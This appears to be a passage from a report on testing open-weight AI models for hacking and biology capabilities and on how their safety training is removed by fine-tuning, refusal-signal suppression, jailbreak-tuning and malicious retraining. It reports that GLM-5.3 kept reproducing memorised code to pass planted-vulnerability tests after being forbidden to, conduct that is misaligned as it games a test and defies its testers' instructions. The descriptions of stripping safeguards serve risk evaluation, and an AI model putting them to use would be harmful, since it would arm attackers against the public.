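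Testers decide which tools and information a model can use and which defences it faces. Z.ai blocked most of the internet and, for CyberGym, removed records of past code changes, which might have contained the fix. As with the biology tests, these limits keep a model from looking up the answer but make the test less realistic. ExploitGym's standard setting switches off some protections that real systems use, so its scores overstate what a model could do against a fully protected target.

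### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. For each open-weight model, it found the closed models with similar scores and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even at release. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months.

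AISI gives less weight to the range results because it has only a few ranges, but the larger gap there is plausible. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step using slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but stalled at the eleventh.

The four-to-seven-month figure measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. It can't be used to predict how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of today's best models. AISI made this point because in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. If open-weight developers couldn't repeat those jumps, the gap would widen again.

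CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. It estimated that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6. To combine several benchmarks into one number, it used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability of success is:

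1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. For example, if one model solves 20% of tasks at a certain difficulty (odds of one to four), a model 400 points higher would solve about 71% (odds of ten to four).

The gap in these estimates is much narrower than it was a year earlier. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag puzzles, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

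### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and published the results a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They ran only a selection of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

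Kimi K3's zero successes out of 41 are strong evidence that it was far behind those models, but they don't show that it could never succeed. If it had a 7% chance of success on each flaw, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven out of ten runs. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

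A model could complete a network attack but not fully exploit a single browser flaw because the two targets are not equally well defended. Chrome is among the most carefully defended programs in the world, whereas a neglected company network may have old software and badly protected accounts. Many real victims resemble that network, so it would be a mistake to treat the zero on ExploitBench as the more important result.

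The average of 17 steps is also a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker who can try many networks needs to succeed only occasionally. If Kimi K3's true completion rate is one run in ten, and each run is independent, it has a 65% chance of completing at least one of ten runs. The true rate is very uncertain with so few runs, and a defended network might notice the failed attempts, but reporting only the average would hide the possibility of a completed run.

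### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights after a two-week delay. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card attributes every improvement to post-training. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Z.ai says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected, although Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Test results for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if both use the same base. Others with enough skill and computing power could also have tried such training on GLM-5.2's public weights.

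Z.ai's own comparison put GLM-5.3 well behind the best closed models, which scored 76.5% and 78.0% on ExploitBench. Six weeks later, Anthropic published an analysis that seemed to put it almost level with them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

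The two results are compatible, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own model from April, while Z.ai compared it with newer models. Comparing the published ExploitBench scores makes this clearer.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
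| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3* |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3* |
| Fable 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3* |

Small differences between testers' scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report, 24% in the joint assessment and 24.4% in Z.ai's table. Z.ai's 32.2% for Kimi K3 also agrees with the government testers' figure, which makes its score for GLM-5.3 easier to believe. It is unclear which model scored 78.0%. Z.ai's table lists it under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives it as the score of Mythos 5. If the figure came from a version with safeguards in place, it may understate what the underlying model can do.

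GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored too closely in Anthropic's tests to tell which is better at building exploits. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, especially as the attempts probably involve only 41 flaws, tried ten times each. On a separate internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Those successes are also too few to rank the two models. The results do show that GLM-5.3 can sometimes finish exploits that earlier open-weight models could not.

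Anthropic also paired GLM-5.3 with human researchers, who used it to find previously unknown flaws in several kinds of software and to build a working exploit from some of them. This is better evidence of real usefulness than any benchmark of old flaws. But it doesn't measure uplift, because the researchers were skilled and no comparison group worked without the model.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but others have found much the same. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. In May, Cheng and colleagues, who also work for Anthropic, predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely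 available in six to twelve months. On ExploitBench, at least, it took about three months. This partly answers AISI's question about whether open-weight models could repeat the jump of April.

GLM-5.3 does less well on long attacks. Irregular's assessment, published in October, found that it completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. In the successful runs, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The scenarios were not identical, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large probably reflects a real gap. Together with AISI's range results, this gap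 suggests that open-weight models have caught up faster at single technical tasks than at sustaining an attack.

### Why testers switch off a closed model's safeguards

A closed model's score depends on whether its safeguards are on. If a filter interrupts Claude halfway through building an exploit, the result reflects the filter rather than Claude's hacking ability. Comparing closed and open-weight models as the public receives them could make the open-weight model look like the better hacker just because no filter interrupted it. SaferAI's unfinished comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude had this problem, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

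For its capability tests, CAISI therefore used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, both closed and open-weight. These refusals could have lowered scores, although they seem to have had little effect on the open-weight models' scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again.

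In a separate set of tests, CAISI turned the outer safeguards back on to measure what an ordinary user could get the models to do. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. A request to build an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or a company checking its own software, so a model that refuses mainly when a request sounds malicious will help both.

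Both comparisons matter for deciding whether to release a model. Testing with safeguards off shows how far open-weight developers are behind. But the risk a release adds depends on what attackers can already use, and they can't normally use Mythos Preview without its restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks that defeated GLM-5.3's refusals failed against safeguarded Claude models. An open-weight model that is four months behind could therefore still be the best tool available to many attackers. A more capable closed model doesn't prove that an open-weight release adds little risk, because the closed model has safeguards.

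### Why the rankings differ

Models sometimes rank differently on different tests because they are good at different things. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of CAISI's capture-the-flag puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, but Mythos Preview scored higher on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%. Item response theory, in the form CAISI uses, gives each model a single ability, so the combined score can't show that one model is better at puzzles and another at exploits. The score also depends on which tests go into it. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

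A model's measured hacking ability depends partly on how successes are counted. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, or about half. Anthropic later reported 56 successes in 410 attempts for the same model, or about 14%. Most of the difference is probably because the first figure counts flaws that the model exploited at least once, while the second counts every attempt, although the test settings may have differed too. The first figure is more relevant to a patient attacker who can practise on their own copy of the software, and the second to someone who gets one chance.

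Memorised code is a harder problem. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change, just as a biology model might recognise an altered protocol. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the code is already in the weights. When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway. The firm has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so the problem doesn't necessarily skew comparisons between open-weight and closed models.

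Some of this knowledge would be useful in a real attack, since many companies run the same open-source software. But a real program contains no planted change for the model to compare with the version it remembers, and the skill won't help with private code the model has never seen. Testers can reduce the problem by using only flaws that became public after a model's training data ends. Anthropic did this for SCONE-bench, its test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. That left only 12 cases, and the set will go out of date as newer models train on newer data.

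The ranges are also becoming too easy for the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Decoder also reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. Until those exist, a high score shows only that a model can attack an undefended network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has done this, but not reliably.

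## What happens when the safety training is removed?

Refusals had little effect on the open-weight models' hacking scores, but they can hide most of a model's knowledge of weapons. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's long-form biology questions because of refusals. Safeguard removal means altering a model so that it no longer refuses, without trying to make it more capable. Researchers have done this to models with one billion to 405 billion weights, often for very little money.

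### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety fine-tuning can teach a model when to refuse without changing its knowledge. A nurse who asks how a virus spreads and an attacker who wants to spread it need much of the same biology. Erasing that biology would leave the model unable to help the nurse, so the developer instead rewards the model for declining the attacker's request. The model can earn that reward just by recognising requests of that kind, so the training makes only a shallow change in behaviour and the knowledge stays in the weights.

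Testers can measure this knowledge even in a model that would refuse to share it. They give it a multiple-choice question and look at the probability it assigns to each option, regardless of what it would write in reply. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, did this with several open-weight models before and after removing their safeguards. The released version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost none of their requests for help with biological weapons, yet it answered 73% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly. After they suppressed its refusals, it complied with 98% of the requests, but its score on the WMDP questions barely changed, rising to 74%.

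This explains why removal costs so little compared with building a model. Whoever removes the safeguards only has to stop the model from declining.

### Further training and signal suppression

People remove refusals in two main ways. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of compliance until it routinely complies. This takes some computing power, but far less than pre-training.

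The other method is to suppress the internal signal that makes the model refuse. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in several models to a single pattern in these numbers. Someone who has the weights can edit them so that the pattern no longer forms, and the model then answers as if the request were harmless. This requires no training, so it takes even less computing power. The "abliterated" models that CTC Sentinel discusses were altered in this way.

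Further training towards compliance can lower the quality of a model's answers more than suppression does. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93% as released and 92% after suppression, but only 70% after the further training. Scores fell less for larger models after this training. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in the study, fell from 97% to 92%. One likely reason for the drop is that a model learns more than compliance from its training examples, including how long and how careful its answers should be.

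Multiple-choice scores stayed almost the same with either method, so they showed none of this damage. A tester who used only further training and multiple-choice questions could easily miss that the altered model had become worse at explaining things. An attacker would notice, and might use suppression instead.

Suppression also produced more compliance than further training did in the Llama models. The further-trained Llama 3.1 8B complied with 73% of the biological requests, and the suppressed version complied with 98%. But Dombrowski and colleagues could not find a suitable signal to suppress in the smallest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and could not make a good suppressed version of Llama 3.1 405B. Testers who try only one method may therefore mistake its failure for a strong safeguard.

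People can also remove refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B on only safe answers, its compliance with the biological requests rose from almost zero to between 74% and 86%. A company that adapts a model for customer service could do the same without noticing, since its customers would rarely ask about pathogens.

### What researchers have shown since 2023

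In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used further training, or fine-tuning, to bring the refusal rate of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest open-weight chat model, below 1%. They needed only one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and spent less than $200. Their result was the first to draw wide attention to the problem. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on a handful of examples.

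Later work removed safeguards more effectively, and from much stronger models. Jailbreak-tuning, first described in 2024, combines further training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Either can work alone, but training removes safeguards more effectively when it includes jailbreaks. In early 2025, FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* reported that DeepSeek R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune all complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning. The report calls the result a model's "evil twin", equally capable but without any limits on what it will help with. The trivia scores show that whether the fine-tuned model is equally capable depends on the method used.

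Bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't always require removing its safety training. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% without changing its weights.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

A model can fail to help an attacker because it refuses or because it lacks the information needed. Removing the safeguards is likely to stop the refusals but not to supply the missing information, so testers need to determine which of the two caused a failure.

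Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 dangerous questions, and each answers ten. Model A gets eight right and Model B gets one right. They would score as equally safe on a refusal test, because both declined 90% of the questions. Even on a test that counted correct answers, Model A would score only eight and Model B one.

The tester then removes the safeguards, and both models answer all 100 questions. If their accuracy stays the same, Model A gives 80 correct answers and Model B gives 10.

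| | Answered | Correct when answered | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as released | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Model A, safeguards removed | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B, as released | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Model B, safeguards removed | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Most of Model A's failures were refusals, and removing the safety training turned them into useful answers. Model B failed mostly because it lacked the necessary knowledge, so it now answers everything but is still wrong nine times out of ten. Those wrong answers might even hinder an attacker who can't tell them from good ones.

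The example assumes that removal does not affect accuracy. If careless training had cut Model A's accuracy from 80% to 30%, the tester would have counted 30 useful answers and underestimated what a more careful attacker could get.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit uses the same multiplication. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

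The most direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers. They therefore measured the two parts separately. For willingness, they used 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and had an automatic grader judge whether each response complied. For knowledge, they used WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the compliance rate by the accuracy gives the estimate:

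effective dangerous capability ≈ share of dangerous requests answered × share of proxy questions correct

The tests covered Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The table applies the formula to the biology results. It uses further training towards compliance as the removal method because only that method has results for every model size.

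| Model | Proxy accuracy as released | Compliance before | Compliance after | Effective capability before | Effective capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 2% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 15% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 3% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 38% | 23% |
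| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 18% | 77% |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This is true overall, though not at every step. Among the Llama models, the gap grows from 32 percentage points at the smallest size to 65 at the largest, but it shrinks slightly between 8B and 70B because the released 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. The capability that remains after the safety training is removed does rise with every increase in Llama model size.

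In the Qwen models, by contrast, the gap widened partly because the larger models refused more before their safety training was removed. The small ones rarely refused even then, so removal had little effect on them. Training the 0.5B model to comply even reduced its compliance and its knowledge. Between the 1.5B and 32B models, the gap grew by about 59 points. About 25 of these came from greater capability after removal, and the other 34 came from the larger model refusing more before it.

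A wide gap between a model's results before and after its safety training is removed is partly a sign that the released model refuses well. A developer could narrow the gap by weakening the refusals, without making anyone safer. For a decision about release, the capability after removal matters more than the gap. The gap still shows how much a developer would underestimate that capability by testing only the released version. Tested that way, Llama 3.1 405B looks about as safe as the 3B model, although it gets far more of the biology questions right.

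The estimate also doesn't correct for guessing. WMDP's questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random and complied with everything would score 25%. The smallest Llama model's 33% is not much higher, and doesn't mean that the model would give an attacker a good answer a third of the time. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that stand in for them, in which case the formula overestimates the danger. They tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist removal.

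### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal signals. Seven kinds were malicious and two were ordinary training on harmless material. Some of the models had only been pre-trained, and five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

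The researchers tried many variations of each kind of tampering on each model and kept the most damaging. This matters because a safeguard can withstand a badly chosen attack but fail against a slightly different one. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each one from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

At least one kind of tampering worked on each of the 21 models. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all of them, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for those with seven or eight billion weights and no added defences. Jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 models, so a developer who tested only against it would have missed the worst case for the other seven. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for the two ordinary forms of harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker who didn't know about jailbreak-tuning would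 have done nearly as well.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the version of a model that scored highest for harmfulness could be one that the tampering had ruined. When they looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Such a model may agree to help with anything, but it has lost most of the knowledge that would make its help dangerous.

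Even with the rule, the harmfulness score reflects both a model's willingness to comply and the quality of its writing. After tampering, post-trained Llama models scored slightly higher than those with only pre-training. The two groups refused about equally often, so the difference seems to have come from the post-trained models' better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models scored lower, partly because they refused more and partly because their answers were worse. Post-training can therefore make a model safer or more dangerous after tampering, depending on how it affects refusals and answer quality.

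The results for larger models are preliminary but similar. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, while the eight-billion-weight models in the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83 respectively. These results provide no evidence that size alone protects a model. Hossain and colleagues did not test the largest open-weight models, which have many times more weights than these and cost more to alter.

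### What prompting misses

Testers who only send prompts to a model can never be sure they have found its worst behaviour. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, and testers may not have tried one that triggers it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tampering with a model could reveal behaviour that prompting misses.

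Che and colleagues worked mainly with models that seemed to have lost their knowledge of a subject through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget the subject rather than just refuse to discuss it. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, producing 65 models with different degrees of unlearning. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

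Che and colleagues rated each unlearning method on how much biology knowledge it removed and how little it damaged the model's other abilities. The best-rated method cut the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

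A low score can therefore make a model seem to lack knowledge that has only been suppressed. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights during further training recovered more than 25 percentage points. One update is far too little to teach a model that much biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. The one method that resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks left its model barely able to write fluently.

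Fine-tuning attacks usually worked at least as well as prompt attacks, so they give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning did at least as well as a private prompt attack that most of the researchers couldn't see, from the UK AI Security Institute. Che and colleagues compare fine-tuning a model to testing a building under heavier loads than it will have to bear. If a model stays harmless after fine-tuning, a prompt probably won't make it dangerous. Tampering tests are therefore also useful to developers of closed models, whose users can still write prompts.

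Tampering also needed less computation than the most advanced prompt attacks. But all the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it is hard to know how well the comparison holds for much larger models or for ones that reason at length before answering.

### A willing model may still be incapable

Removing safety training is cheap and works on most models, so researchers now treat it as a standard stress test for open-weight models. But Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no results from tampering tests.

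A high compliance rate in this test can overstate the danger a model poses. The unaltered Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74% of the biological weapons requests, but a model that small is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult experiment. StrongREJECT scores can also mislead, because they rate how specific and convincing an answer is, and such an answer can still be wrong.

The same is true of Kimi K3, a much stronger model. According to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, the model's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. Refusals therefore don't explain why it never took full control of a program on ExploitBench, and removing the safeguards would have helped an attacker little on those tasks.

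A low score on the biology and hacking tests after removal also needs checking, because the removal may have failed or damaged the model. Testers can check for both by measuring the altered model's refusal rate and general ability. If the model now complies and has kept its general ability, it probably fails the tests because it can't yet do the tasks. An attacker with more skill and money could still try to train it to do them.

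## How far could a skilled attacker push the model beyond removing refusals?

Someone who has removed a model's refusals can keep training it to make it better at biology or hacking. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025, using malicious fine-tuning to make it as dangerous as the company could in both fields. In a paper later accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3. That result is reassuring only if OpenAI tried at least as hard as a real attacker would.

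### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, knows machine learning well and has the computing systems needed for large-scale training. The attacker can also collect training material in a dangerous field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, at least 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent to remove Llama 2's refusals. They can do a lot of extra post-training but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

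OpenAI had a good reason for the last condition, since a group that could build its own gpt-oss would gain little from the release. But money alone may not separate attackers who could build such a model from those who couldn't. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, according to OpenAI's model card. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. The assumption therefore depends mostly on the attacker lacking expertise, data and the money for failed attempts.

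OpenAI defines High capability in biology by what a model does for novices. Skilled attackers matter under this definition because they could train the model and publish it for novices to download. A novice could not have assembled some of the training data, and OpenAI treats this as a reason to think its results are closer to an upper limit on what novices could gain.

The study does not cover anyone with more resources than this. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then releases the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but the retraining could make the model better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that training for general science or security work could have this side effect.

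### Two stages of training

OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to higher scores. It used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that system.

In the first stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. This stage removed safeguards, as the studies by Dombrowski and Hossain did, but with a more expensive method.

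In the second stage, OpenAI tried to improve the particular skills an attacker would want. It trained one version of gpt-oss on biology and web browsing, and another on hacking puzzles. It didn't expect dramatic improvements in general ability, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before release.

OpenAI also tested a version that had been through only the first stage, which helps show how many people could make the model dangerous. Almost anyone can train a model to stop refusing, but far fewer people can give it expensive training in virology, though any of them could share the resulting model. Thinking Machines describes only training to remove refusals in its tests of Inkling, so those results don't show how much further a skilled attacker could go.

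### Biology

The biology version improved substantially on many tests during training. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to removing the model's refusals and to web browsing. The clearest example is the long-form questions about creating a biological threat, where the model went from refusing nearly everything to beating the expert baseline.

An attacker with much less than a million dollars could have obtained a good part of the improvement, because the released gpt-oss could already use a browser and removing refusals is cheap. But OpenAI also trained the model further to search well, and an attacker who skipped that step would probably have gained less from browsing.

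The table compares the fully trained biology version with o3, with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with human experts. It draws on OpenAI's paper and model card.

| Test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile, below the consensus |
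| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median |
| Long-form questions | Lower | About equal to all three | Above the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher than all three | Below the 80th percentile |

gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to matter, and two other documents show o3 ahead. OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best model on that test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss for the paper that reported the lead and the released version for the model card.

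On TroubleshootingBench, both the trained version of gpt-oss and the original beat the other open-weight models by more than chance would explain. This result is the exception to OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. It is stronger evidence than a lead on a public benchmark, because no model could have seen the questions before.

SecureBio also tested the trained model. On average across four written tests, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The virology test had only 101 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A lead of 3 to 5 points on that test alone could easily be luck, but the average over four tests is more reliable. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand, and found it less reliable and less thorough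 than o3. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 because they came out too late.

Performing at or below o3's level is less reassuring the closer o3 was to High, and in biology o3 was close. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High. A modest improvement in the model's ability to correct protocols might therefore have changed the verdict.

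On the other hand, OpenAI's comparison was demanding. It used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. OpenAI also put more effort into gpt-oss than into o3, which got no extra biology training for the comparison. If gpt-oss was still no better, it was probably the weaker model.

### Hacking

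For the hacking version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, including ones at high school and university level. The model could run commands on a test computer and browse the web. OpenAI kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

After the training, the model's score on the professional puzzles was only slightly higher. The rise could be due to chance, and the score was still three percentage points below o3's. The scoring was generous, because OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model would be expected to succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

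OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them unaided, although OpenAI expected a human professional could complete all five. OpenAI implies in its paper that models had some success when given hints, but states in its model card that they completed none even with hints. Either way, the trained model lacked skills it would need to carry out an attack by itself.

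OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the result. It trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Letting gpt-oss retry a puzzle hundreds of times would have raised its success rate further, but that is practical only where failed attempts go unnoticed.

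### Why the training worked better in biology

Removing refusals and adding browsing helped most in biology but were of almost no use in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something that helped it make progress in only 4%.

The tests also require different abilities. A biology question often depends on an obscure fact, which a model that can search the web may find. A hacking puzzle takes many steps on a computer, and each mistake can waste time or mislead the model. OpenAI found that gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security. It spent too long on slow commands, used its tools incorrectly, abandoned promising approaches or gave up and guessed.

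A few hundred puzzles were unlikely to fix such general weaknesses, especially in a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively to work as an agent. The result is evidence that this kind of training doesn't help much, rather than that hacking ability is inherently hard to add. An attacker who found a better way to make gpt-oss manage long tasks might have improved its hacking without training it on any new material about hacking.

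### What outside reviewers could check

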